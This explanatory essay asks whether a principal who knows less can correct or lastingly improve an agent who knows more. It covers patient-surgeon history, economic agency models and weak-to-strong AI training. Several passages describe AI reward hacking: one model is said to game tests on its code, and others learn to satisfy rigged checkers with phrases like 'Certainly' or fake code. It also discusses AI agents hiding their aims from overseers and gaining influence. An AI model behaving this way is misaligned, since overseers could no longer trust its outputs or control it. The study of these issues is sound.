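# Can a principal improve an agent whose expertise exceeds the principal's own?

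## What it means to improve an agent who knows more

People often oversee others who know more than they do. Patients hire surgeons, lay boards supervise executives, chief executives manage specialists, and more and more people direct AI systems that outperform them at the task. In economists' terms, the principal has authority over the work, and the agent, human or machine, does it on the principal's behalf. The expertise gap is the amount by which the agent outperforms the principal at the task. A principal facing a wide gap can still choose, reward and replace an agent, but it is much less obvious that the principal can correct the agent or improve it.

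### A patient and her surgeons

In June 1974 the American journalist Rose Kushner found a lump in her breast. Surgeons at the time followed a "one-step" routine. They anesthetized the patient, took a sample of the lump and, if it was malignant, removed the breast immediately, so she learned the result only after she woke. Kushner read the medical literature and asked for a biopsy alone, with time to decide afterwards. Nineteen surgeons refused, according to Rosenbaum's encyclopedia entry *Rose Kushner* (2009); The Cancer Letter's *Rose Kushner* (2023) puts the number at nine. She found one who agreed. When the biopsy showed cancer, she traveled to Buffalo for a modified radical mastectomy, which spares the chest muscles. The standard Halsted radical mastectomy removed those muscles along with the breast and lymph nodes.

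Kushner got the treatment she wanted, and the surgeons who had turned her away presumably treated their next patient just as before. A patient in her position has four kinds of thing she might do:

- *Selection* is choosing among agents, or among one agent's outputs, without changing the agent. Kushner did this by asking surgeon after surgeon.
- *Incentives* tie pay, reputation or the threat of dismissal to results that the principal can see. A patient might, in principle, pay more for an operation that goes well.
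- *Correction* is finding a fault in a particular piece of work and getting the agent to put it right, as when a patient notices that the consent form names the wrong breast.
- *Durable improvement* is a change in the agent that makes its later work better when the principal is not intervening. A surgeon who hears one patient's objection and from then on offers everybody a separate biopsy has changed in this way.

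A principal durably improves an agent only if the agent would have done worse without the principal and the difference lasts after the principal stops. Merely selecting a surgeon doesn't meet the first condition, because the surgeon would have operated the same way on someone else. A bonus may change how the surgeon works, but perhaps only while the bonus lasts. Correcting a consent form protects one patient, but the next form may have the same mistake.

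Kushner then tried to durably improve a whole profession, and her case shows how hard the tests are to apply. She published a book in 1975, testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1976, and in the late 1970s was the only non-physician on a National Institutes of Health panel that recommended separating biopsy from treatment. In *The Trailblazer Who Ensured Women With Breast Cancer Had a Choice*, the historian of medicine Barron Lerner credits her with "helping to abolish" the one-step procedure. The breast surgeon Kaufman (2020), in *ASO Author Reflections*, names her among the first lay advocates to lead that change.

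But surgeons had other reasons to change. *Entrenched practices and other biases* (Montini and Graham, 2015) traces the decline of the radical mastectomy. A Scottish physician, McWhirter, was using smaller operations with radiation as early as 1941, and the American surgeon George Crile Jr. published his own results in 1961. By 1990, all but one of the trials had favored lesser surgery or found it as good. Mammograms caught tumors earlier, and hospitals and radiologists stood to earn more from lumpectomy followed by radiotherapy. By the late 1970s surgeons were already doing biopsies on outpatients, and patients were demanding that biopsy and surgery be separate steps. Patients clearly played some part (the surgeon Susan Love told a television interviewer in 1985 that women who refused mastectomy had forced the alternative), but nobody can test how surgery would have changed without them.

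It is also unclear how much the panel's advice changed practice. *Changing Practice Patterns in the Management of Primary Breast Cancer* (1990) examined the records of 573 patients in ten Washington State hospitals and found no change consistent with the recommendation for a two-step procedure. A principal can win the argument and have the experts' own institutions adopt the advice without changing what the experts do.

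### What the less expert party may still know

Kushner never learned to operate, so the gap in surgical expertise did not narrow, but she did learn the state of the evidence. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) separates a field's primary questions, such as which operation works best, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers make of it. He allows that someone who has mastered only the secondary questions, as Kushner did, is an expert in a weak sense.

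A principal who has read nothing on a subject may still know her own goals and circumstances better than the agent does. It is for a patient to say whether she would accept a somewhat higher risk of recurrence in exchange for a smaller operation. Montini and Graham cite Canadian figures in which more than half of the women who lived at least an hour and a half from a radiotherapy center had a mastectomy. The smaller operation would have required about 25 daily trips to the center, and a patient knows better than her surgeon whether she can make them.

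The principal may also see the outcome but cannot infer from it what the agent did. As the economist Kenneth Arrow (1984) points out in *The Economics of Agency*, the outcome also depends on chance. A patient whose cancer never returns after surgery cannot tell whether a less extensive operation would have worked as well. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it.

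Arrow thought the relationship between patient and physician fitted principal-agent theory "almost perfectly", but noted that physicians' fees did not depend on results, with malpractice liability as a partial exception. He thought professional ethics and reputation, in large part, held physicians to their duties instead. Sharma (1997), in *Professional as agent*, goes further and argues that hiring a professional differs in kind from an owner's hiring a manager. Formal models of delegation mostly concern an agent whose effort or information is hidden. Expertise adds a further problem, because a principal who lacks the agent's skill could watch everything the agent does and still not know whether it was right.

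### Can a non-expert only choose?

Some philosophical work suggests that non-experts can select experts but do little else. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), when experts conflict, a layperson can try to assess either the issue or the experts, but assessing the issue is "extremely unpromising" because the experts' training gives them such an edge. If this is right, it is also a reason to doubt that laypeople can correct experts, since finding a fault in an expert's work means assessing the issue.

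Goldman gave the problem its usual form, in which a novice hears two putative experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field worth relying on, and lacks the time or ability to become an expert before having to decide. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily "blind". Goldman thinks this is too strong, and examines five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

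An expert's arguments help a novice less than one would hope. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and the novice is also badly placed to judge whether they support the conclusion. But the novice can observe how two experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some evidence that the first knows more, although a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

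Counting heads has a flaw that a little probability brings out. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that a first and a second expert believe a hypothesis $H$. On learning both, the novice should multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not } H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X \text{ and } H)}{P(Y\mid X \text{ and not } H)}.$$

The left-hand fraction is the weight of the first expert's word alone. If the second expert believes whatever the first believes, the right-hand fraction is 1 divided by 1, and the agreement adds nothing. The same holds if the second expert agrees 80 percent of the time whether or not $H$ is true. Agreement adds weight only to the extent that the second expert would have been more likely to disagree if $H$ were false. Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general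 principle and argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra holds for a follower who copies blindly, but a novice will rarely know how many real experts resemble that follower.

Evidence of bias is easier to find. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who found in 1999 that 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But he suspects that track records may be the best source of evidence about experts, because a novice may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it later. In 2000, almost nobody could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right demonstrates expertise to novices.

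Checking an expert's track record works when the results eventually become visible, as with eclipse predictions and air conditioner repairs. It works badly for credence goods, and jurors can't look up a witness's past record. All five kinds of evidence bear on which expert to believe, but using them doesn't improve either expert.

### Checking, and drawing out

AI researchers have made the main argument that non-experts can do more than choose. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gives as one reason for his optimism that "evaluation is easier than generation", which he believes holds in many domains, including his own research. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), he adds that AI systems could be trained to help evaluate. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*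 (2025) gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and a website such as Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

The website example also shows how a principal's check can lead to a correction. A user who cannot code can report that the login page fails, and the engineers can fix it. The principal has to detect the fault but doesn't need to know how to fix it.

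Checking work may be somewhat easier than doing it, but not by enough to matter. In *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner's recent blog posts*, Aaron Scher grants that a reader with modest skills can tell terrible research from the rest, but he does not expect this to be enough. The margin also varies by task. For example, a patient who can notice that a form lists the wrong breast cannot check whether the surgeon removed the right lymph nodes.

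A third answer needs even less from the principal. Kushner was asking surgeons to use a skill they already had. Every surgeon who refused her knew how to take a biopsy and stop there, because the biopsy was the first half of the routine operation. Elicitation means getting an agent to use an ability it already has instead of teaching it a new one, and the idea is most developed in AI research. In 2023 OpenAI researchers trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level model supervised only by a GPT-2-level model made up a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) takes up the hypothesis that weak supervision brings out "latent knowledge" and does not instill entirely new capabilities.

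### Why training an AI model differs from managing a person

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) across an enormous amount of text, and after each batch of predictions a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct words more probable. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. In fine-tuning on labeled examples, developers supply questions with the answers they want, and the same procedure makes those answers more probable.

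In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of learning from supplied ones. A judge scores the model's answers, and the program shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The judge may be a person, another model, or software that runs tests.

Such a judge only selects among outputs, but training on its selections produces lasting improvement in the agent. Suppose that a model answers some kind of question well one time in ten. A user who can recognize a good answer and asks for eight will find at least one 57 percent of the time, but the model itself doesn't change. Suppose instead that a developer trains the model on such verdicts, and that each round of training doubles the odds of a good answer. After five rounds the odds have gone from 1:9 to 32:9, and the model answers well 78 percent of the time with nobody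 checking. The real figures vary enormously, but the mechanism is the same.

Employers can do nothing quite like this. A patient who picks the best of eight surgeons doesn't change any of them, and a hospital that hires and fires on results for twenty years mainly changes who works there. People do learn from praise and rejection, but that learning depends on their own attention and interest, and no employer can adjust it directly. Most AI users can't directly adjust what an AI learns either. Someone who corrects a chatbot in conversation is closer to Kushner's position than to a developer's, because the correction is usually lost when the conversation ends, unless the system keeps notes or the developer later trains on the exchange.

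If the judge prefers an answer that only looks good, training makes that answer common too, and the model learns to earn approval in ways that don't improve its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* describes Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early model with heavy reinforcement learning, as prone to gaming the tests on its code. Also, no judge can reward a good answer that the model never produces, which is one reason it matters whether a weak principal is teaching or eliciting.

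### The kinds of evidence

Economic models and learning theory can show that an outcome is possible or impossible under certain assumptions, but not that a hospital or an AI laboratory meets those assumptions. Randomized trials of feedback and coaching give a good estimate of what professionals would have done anyway, because they have a control group. But the person giving the feedback may be a fellow professional, in which case there is little or no expertise gap. Studies of patients, boards and managers do involve an expertise gap, but usually have no control group.

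In experiments where people judge machines, the experimenter knows the correct answers and the participants do not. The experimenter can therefore count how often a person's intervention helped and how often it did harm. The machine usually stays fixed throughout, so these experiments can test selection and correction but are of little use for studying durable improvement.

Experiments in which a weak AI model trains a stronger one can combine a known gap in expertise, known correct answers and a lasting change in the stronger model. *Trust Functions* (2026) gives the usual motive for these experiments: people stop being reliable supervisors as models approach and pass human performance. However, a small model stands in for the human, and it may make different mistakes than a person would. AI systems in practical use have human supervisors and real stakes, but often nobody has the correct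 answers needed to score the systems or their supervisors.

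## What economic models predict for a principal who knows less

In nearly all economic models of delegation, the principal lacks some of the agent's information but reasons as well as the agent and knows what the agent wants. The last two conditions would not hold if the principal were an eight-year-old who owned a company.

### Paying for what the principal can see

In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström worked out how a principal should pay an agent whose effort she cannot observe. She sees only the result, which depends partly on luck, so she has to base the pay on the result.

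*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the idea with a gold mine. A good find is worth 2,000 dollars and a poor one 500. Hard work raises the miner's chance of a good find from one in three to two in three. His utility from a wage is its square root, and working hard reduces his utility by 10. On a flat wage he shirks, because hard work reduces his utility and earns him nothing extra.

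If the employer could watch the miner, she could offer him 100 dollars for hard work and expect to keep 1,400. Since she can't, she has to offer a bonus $w$ for a good find. Hard work raises his chance of the bonus by only a third, so he works hard only if $\sqrt{w}/3$ is at least 10, which takes a bonus of 900 dollars. (Rauba and colleagues put it at 100, but that leaves out the miner's effort when he works hard and finds little.) The bonus would get him to work hard, but the employer would then expect to keep 900 dollars, less than the 1,000 she can expect if she pays nothing and lets him shirk.

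Holmström also showed that pay should depend on anything else that carries information about effort, such as the amount of rock moved. This is more useful to an employer who knows what good work looks like but can't see it than to a patient who doesn't know how to judge a surgeon's work.

In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled jobs in which the principal can measure only some of the work. For example, a teacher on a flat salary might work 40 hours a week, split evenly between material on the test and teaching pupils to reason. If the value of the teaching is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other, it is 20 × 20, or 400. A bonus for test scores that moves ten hours onto test material cuts the value to 300, and one that leads the teacher to spend all 40 hours on it cuts the value to zero. The school may therefore do best to pay no bonus. This problem is especially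 likely with experts, because the less a principal understands the work, the less of it she can measure.

### Advice from a biased expert

A principal can also ask the expert what to do and then decide for herself, instead of paying for results. Suppose that the right size of an operation for a patient is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The surgeon can see $\theta$ and the patient cannot. If the patient chooses an operation of size $a$, she loses $(a-\theta)^2$. The surgeon prefers a larger operation, of size $\theta+b$, where $b$ is his bias. The patient knows $b$, but she can't check what the surgeon says, and he faces no penalty for lying.

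Suppose an expert knows the true value $\theta$, and the principal wants to act on $\theta$ while he wants her to act on $\theta + b$. He can't credibly tell her $\theta$. If she believed exact numbers, he would add $b$ to every one. She would expect this and subtract $b$, so he would add more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that he can credibly give only vague advice, in effect reporting which of several intervals contains $\theta$.

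Take two messages, "small" and "large", with a boundary at $t$. On hearing "small" the patient chooses the middle of the lower interval, $t/2$, and on hearing "large" she chooses $(1+t)/2$. A surgeon who sees exactly $t$ must be indifferent between the messages, so his preferred size, $t+b$, must lie halfway between her two choices:

$$t+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2}+\frac{1+t}{2}\right),\quad\text{which gives}\quad t=\frac{1}{2}-2b.$$

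With $b=0.1$ the boundary is at 0.3, so "small" covers the lowest 30 percent of cases and "large" covers the rest. The advice is very coarse even though the agent knows the exact answer.

With more messages, the same condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by $4b$. For $N$ intervals to fit between 0 and 1, $2N(N-1)b$ must be less than 1, and the largest $N$ that satisfies this is the most messages the patient can tell apart. An interval of length $L$ adds $L^3/12$ to her expected loss, and adding these up gives

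$$\text{loss after advice}=\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

At $b=0.1$ only two messages are possible, and the principal's loss is about 0.031. With no advice she would choose 0.5 and lose $1/12$, or about 0.083. When $b$ is $1/4$ or more, only one message is possible, which amounts to no advice.

These figures describe the best case. The patient and surgeon may also settle into a pattern where she ignores his advice, so he has no reason to find anything out. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that neither can escape this pattern alone.

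However, the formula assumes a single message that always arrives as sent, and occasional errors can help. In *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), messages go astray once in 126 times. A patient who hears "small" must then allow for a mistake, so she chooses something larger than she otherwise would. The surgeon wants a larger choice, so he becomes willing to distinguish three cases instead of two. At $b=0.1$, the patient's loss falls only slightly, from 37/1200 to 36/1200.

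### Letting the expert decide

The patient could instead let the surgeon decide. The surgeon would then always choose $\theta+b$, and the patient's loss would be $b^2$. At $b=0.1$ that is 0.01, about a third of her loss when she hears the surgeon's advice and decides herself.

| Bias $b$ | Messages | Loss if she decides after advice | Loss if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
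| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

In this example, the patient does better by delegating whenever the expert's advice is at all informative, because with two or more messages the second term of the loss formula is already at least $b^2$, the loss from delegating. Delegating is worse only when $b$ exceeds about 0.289, and at that level of bias she would ignore the expert's advice. This threshold equals the standard deviation of $\theta$, which measures her initial uncertainty. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty, so the less she knows, the more bias she should accept.

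This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct an expert by overruling him. A patient who delegates at $b=0.1$ knows that every operation will be 0.1 too large. If she subtracted 0.1 once, by surprise, she would get exactly the operation she wants. But a surgeon who expects her to trim his figures will inflate them, and she ends up back with the two vague messages, which leave her worse off than if she had accepted the bias.

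The principal therefore gains by giving up the power, if she can do so credibly. Dessein found that keeping even a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

Other economists have found exceptions, some in ordinary situations. Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* shows that a veto can beat delegation if it deters the agent from proposing poor projects and such projects are common enough. *Accept or Reject* models a yes-or-no decision and finds that an uninformed principal gets the same outcome whether she takes the agent's advice or delegates. Who decides may also affect what an expert chooses to learn about a case. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with full control learns only what he himself would like to do, but one who has to persuade someone else may learn things useful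 to both.

The patient in the worked example had no information of her own and no way to check anything. The case for delegation weakens once she has some information.

### Authority without information

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board can reject any plan its chief executive proposes. But if the directors know nothing about the alternatives, their best choice is to approve the plan, since an alternative picked blindly might be far worse. The executive then has real authority even though the board has formal authority.

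In their model the agent works to find out what several possible projects would yield, and succeeds with probability $e$. The principal makes her own inquiries and succeeds with probability $E$. If she succeeds, she picks her favorite project, worth $B$ to her. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes his own favorite and she approves it, which on average gives her a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$. Leaving aside the cost of her inquiries, she can expect

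$$EB+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

But $e$ depends on $E$. An agent who expects the principal to overrule him gains less from finding things out, so he makes less effort to. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $e$ equals $1-E$. A principal who never learns anything then gets $0.8B$. One who is informed half the time gets $0.5B$ from her own choices and $0.2B$ from the agent's, or $0.7B$ in all. She does worse than the principal who knows nothing until she is informed three-quarters of the time.

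The agent may also withhold information that would help the principal check his work. Aghion and Tirole find that when the principal's and agent's interests differ enough, the agent has less reason to share such information if the principal can overrule him than if he makes the final decision.

The result applies only to work in which the agent has to search for good ideas. Where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking unambiguously makes the agent behave better. A patient who checks that the consent form names the correct breast is closer to auditing for embezzlement than to second-guessing the surgeon's plan.

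A footnote in the paper describes another power the principal has. Suppose that one of three serious projects would lose her money, and the agent can prove which one it is. The principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. She doesn't need to know which project it is, but she must be able to recognize his proof.

### Agents who agree with the boss

A principal who can't check the work might instead compare it with her own estimate. Suppose a boss wants to know the best value for a design setting, and her rough guess is 60. An engineer takes careful measurements and gets 51. If nobody will ever learn the true value, she can reward the engineer only for coming close to the boss's guess.

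This works well as long as the engineer doesn't know the boss's guess, because his best prediction of her guess is his best estimate of the truth. He therefore measures carefully and reports 51. Once he finds out that she thinks it is 60, he does better to report 60. The boss pays him and takes his agreement as confirmation, although she has learned nothing from his report.

Prendergast (1993) analyzes this problem in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. The engineer in the example conforms because of his incentives, not because he is naturally servile. His boss needs some way to reward effort and has only her own opinion to compare his work with. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort to keep its workers honest.

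The model bears directly on correction. When a less expert boss objects to a report, she reveals what she believes, and an agent whose pay depends on her approval learns what to say next time. If her error is systematic, meaning that she errs in the same direction every time, the agent's work will get worse in that direction while she thinks it is improving. (Reward hacking in AI models raises the same worry.)

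The economist Robin Hanson thinks the theory misses how real yes-men behave. In *Why Yes Men*, he points out that Prendergast's boss should hide her opinion until the last moment, but real bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs. He suggests that these bosses may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. If he is right, the boss gets what she wants and the organization is worse off. Prendergast's logic still applies to a principal who sincerely wants the truth, and keeping her opinion to herself is an easy precaution.

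### Services the buyer cannot judge

The seller of a credence good often both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. *The Economics of Credence Goods* uses the example of a car owner at a garage. The mechanic may do too little work, or he may do too much, which economists call overprovision. In an example from Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), a mechanic replaces a filter that only needed cleaning. He may also overcharge by cleaning the old filter and billing for a new one.

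In a 2006 survey of the theory, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer explained how prices alone can sometimes keep the mechanic honest. Suppose that cleaning a filter costs him 20 dollars and replacing it costs him 60. If he charges 50 and 90, he makes 30 dollars either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong job. The owner doesn't need to know anything about engines, but she must be able to see whether the filter is new, because otherwise he will clean it and charge her 90. Legal liability helps with the opposite fault, doing too little, because it requires the mechanic to make the car run.

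Reputation can destroy the whole value of the trade between an expert and his customers. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with a model of car repair. Some cars need a new engine and others only a tune-up. An honest mechanic wants to do whichever is right, and a bad one always replaces the engine. Each motorist can see what the mechanic did for earlier customers but not what their cars needed.

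Every new engine therefore makes the mechanic look worse, even if the car needed it. Suppose motorists start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that he is bad, and half of all cars need new engines. After he replaces one engine, they should raise that chance to 18 percent, after two to 31 percent, and after three to 47 percent. If they stop hiring him at 40 percent, an honest mechanic who has replaced two engines has a strong reason to give the next car a tune-up, whatever is wrong with it. Motorists can work this out, so they stop hiring him at 31 percent. He then has the same temptation after one replacement, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so nobody hires him even at the start.

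The collapse depends on each motorist caring only about her own car. Ely and Välimäki show that it can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. The owner of a taxi fleet might have such objectives, since she gains from finding out which mechanics are honest. Limited memory helps less. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines motorists who see only a mechanic's recent jobs. The market still collapses when their memory is long, and when it is short the market survives only because motorists never learn enough to change their decisions. A principal who selects on visible behavior, without knowing what the situation called for, can push a good expert into acting badly.

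### Are smarter agents more trouble?

None of the problems so far arose because the agent was clever, a point Hanson has stressed. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had warned that AI systems will be very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. He thought these measures would diverge over time from what people want, and that people would gradually lose control. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have studied agency failures at length and that "this literature has not found that smarter agents are more problematic". They have found that agency problems get worse when agents hide more, when outcomes are noisier, and when agents can easily coordinate. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, yet the losses are usually modest.

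He gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse as the available agents become more capable, and he suspects the child does better. He puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, imagines a child in a worse position than Hanson's. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it and look after her. She has no résumés or references and must rely on whatever interview or work trial she can devise. Some applicants want to help her, some want to please her in the short run, and some want her money. Greater ability makes the first group more useful, but it also makes the other two better at passing the interview. Hanson's child therefore benefits from more capable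 agents only if something screens or restrains them.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks Hanson's argument relies on strong institutions to restrain the agent. Economists mostly study agents whom a court can punish, and most of their results no longer apply without enforceable contracts. Armstrong notes that Edward V of England, a child king, lost his throne to his own protector, Richard III, and that the chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king 36 days into his reign. These examples don't show that a gap in ability caused the overthrows, because ministers and generals have also overthrown plenty of adult kings. To show that, Armstrong would need to compare how often child and adult kings were overthrown.

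Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature with help from several economists. They didn't think enforcement was the main weakness in Hanson's case, since people who found they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would stop using them. This assumes that people would find out in time. They mainly objected that the models rarely describe the situation in dispute. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also give the principal a full list of the agent's possible actions, so they don't cover harm from an action the principal never thought of. The models are also brittle, since a small change in assumptions can transform the best contract.

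Christiano said that his scenario didn't require unusually large agency losses. He worried about what AI systems would later do with the wealth and influence they had built up, which these models don't cover.

Hanson answered that one can complain about unproven assumptions in any theory. He said that real principals are surely unaware of a great deal, so if models that ignore this failed to explain much of what goes wrong in practice, economists would have good reason to write better ones. He concluded that his critics should either show that AI differs in kind from ordinary cases or build the missing models themselves. Carlier replied that, according to the economists he had asked, the conclusions of models with unaware principals follow almost immediately from their assumptions, so one learns little from them. Hanson did not consider this an objection, because he thought the same was true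 of supply and demand.

Hanson is right about what the literature contains, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests, because its models assume that principal and agent are both perfectly rational. The agent has more information but isn't more intelligent. In the surgeon example, a gullible patient who believed every number would end up about where delegation would have left her. At a bias of 0.1 she would do better than the shrewd patient, who loses 0.031, but at a bias of 0.6 she would lose more than twice as much as if she had ignored the surgeon. She is therefore safe only if the surgeon's aims are close to hers, and the models assume she knows whether they are. Cotra's child has to find out what the applicants' aims are, and they may be better at hiding them than she is at discovering them.

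### Where there is room for correction

In Holmström's model, and in his later one with Milgrom, the principal can only set incentives. The motorists in Ely and Välimäki's model can only choose whether to hire. Sobel and Crawford's patient can reject a recommendation but can't find the fault in it, and Dessein's results suggest she is mostly better off giving up the power to change it. Prendergast's boss is in the worst position, because trying to correct the agent's work may add her own mistakes to it.

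Aghion and Tirole allow for real correction when the principal has learned the answer herself, when she can recognize a particular kind of wrongdoing, or when the agent can give her proof that she can check. They also describe an arrangement in which the agent proceeds without permission and the principal can stop the project later at some cost. She then needs to notice only the large failures, after they have begun to show.

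Durable improvement is almost entirely missing from these models because the agent's skill is fixed and he never learns from the principal. They therefore can't be used to test whether a less expert principal can improve a more expert agent. Aghion and Tirole come nearest, since their agent finds out more when the principal interferes less, but this lasts only as long as she holds back. They also mention that a principal might use recruitment and training to bring an agent's aims closer to her own, but they then treat those aims as given.

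## What learning theory predicts when weak feedback trains a strong learner

Learning theory studies agents whose skill changes in response to feedback, so it can address whether a principal who judges badly can still make a good agent better. The economists' models leave this question out.

### Training on a weak judge's choices

Suppose an agent answers a question correctly with probability $p$. It produces two answers independently, and the principal picks the one she thinks is better. If only one is right, she picks it with probability $q$. A developer then trains the agent until its answers match the mix of answers she picked.

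Both answers are right with probability $p^2$, and then it doesn't matter which she picks. One is right and one wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$. After training, the agent's accuracy is therefore

$$p' = p^2+2p(1-p)q = p+p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

The last term is positive whenever $q$ is above one half, so any judge who does better than chance improves the agent. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.6$, training raises accuracy to 0.55 after one round, about 0.60 after two, and 0.89 after ten. This judge needs 26 rounds to get the agent to 0.996, while a perfect judge would need three. The improvement depends on how well the judge compares two attempts at the task, not on how well she could do it herself.

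Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze a general version in which users choose among any number of outputs and a new model learns from their choices. The formula above is the case with two outputs, one right and one wrong. They prove that each round raises the average reward by at least an amount proportional to the reward's variance. In the formula, this variance is $p(1-p)$. It is largest when the agent is right half the time, and zero when the agent is never right, because the principal then has no good output to pick. Repeated training removes the variation that improvement depends on, until the model produces only what its users like best.

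### When the principal's errors have a pattern

The principal may prefer wrong answers on some questions. Suppose that on a fifth of them it prefers the wrong answer nine times in ten, so that $q$ is 0.1 there and still 0.6 elsewhere. In one round, accuracy on those questions falls from 0.50 to 0.30, while accuracy on the rest rises to 0.55. Overall accuracy is $0.8\times0.55+0.2\times0.30$, or 0.50, so there is no gain in the first round. Later rounds raise overall accuracy, because accuracy on the misjudged fifth can't fall below zero while the rest keeps improving, but they can never raise it above 80 percent.

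A principal who judges more accurately on average can therefore end up with a worse agent in the long run. Suppose one principal picks the right answer 90 percent of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 10 percent of the time on the rest, or 74 percent overall. Her systematic errors on the last fifth cap her agent at 80 percent, and she may never notice because the agent increasingly gives the answers she prefers on those questions. Another principal picks the right answer only 51 percent of the time, but on every question. Her random errors slow her agent's improvement but don't cap it, so it passes 80 percent after about 70 rounds and keeps improving.

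Experiments with language models support the first half of this conclusion. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, consider a checker that accepts or rejects single answers instead of comparing two. They define

$$J=\text{share of right answers accepted}-\text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

and prove, in a simplified model of a common training method, that accuracy climbs toward 100 percent when $J$ is positive and falls toward zero when it is negative. The size of $J$ affects only the speed. When they trained a small model to write Python with random errors added to the checker's verdicts, learning turned into unlearning at about $J=0$, as predicted. In another coding experiment, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average test score was 0.892 when the checker wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted 5 percent of answers, and 0.851 when both rates were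 40 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between settings mean little, but the cost of so much noise was clearly modest.

Patterned errors did much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. With an accurate checker, accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 percent. They then rigged the checker to accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it, and their accuracy stalled below the normal level. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero because the models learned to write what looked like computer code followed by a made-up result. Answers in that style had been worse than average from the start, so the checker was reinforcing bad arithmetic.

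The checker's overall error rate didn't predict the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number stalled progress. One that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Consistently rejecting good work did less harm than consistently accepting bad work. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one of the models learned to reply in Chinese, and its arithmetic still improved. An agent can improve despite such rejections only if it has another way of doing good work that the principal will accept. Using a perfect checker at one training step in ten also mostly eliminated the stalls, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every other step. A principal with a mild blind spot might therefore need only an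 occasional audit against ground truth.

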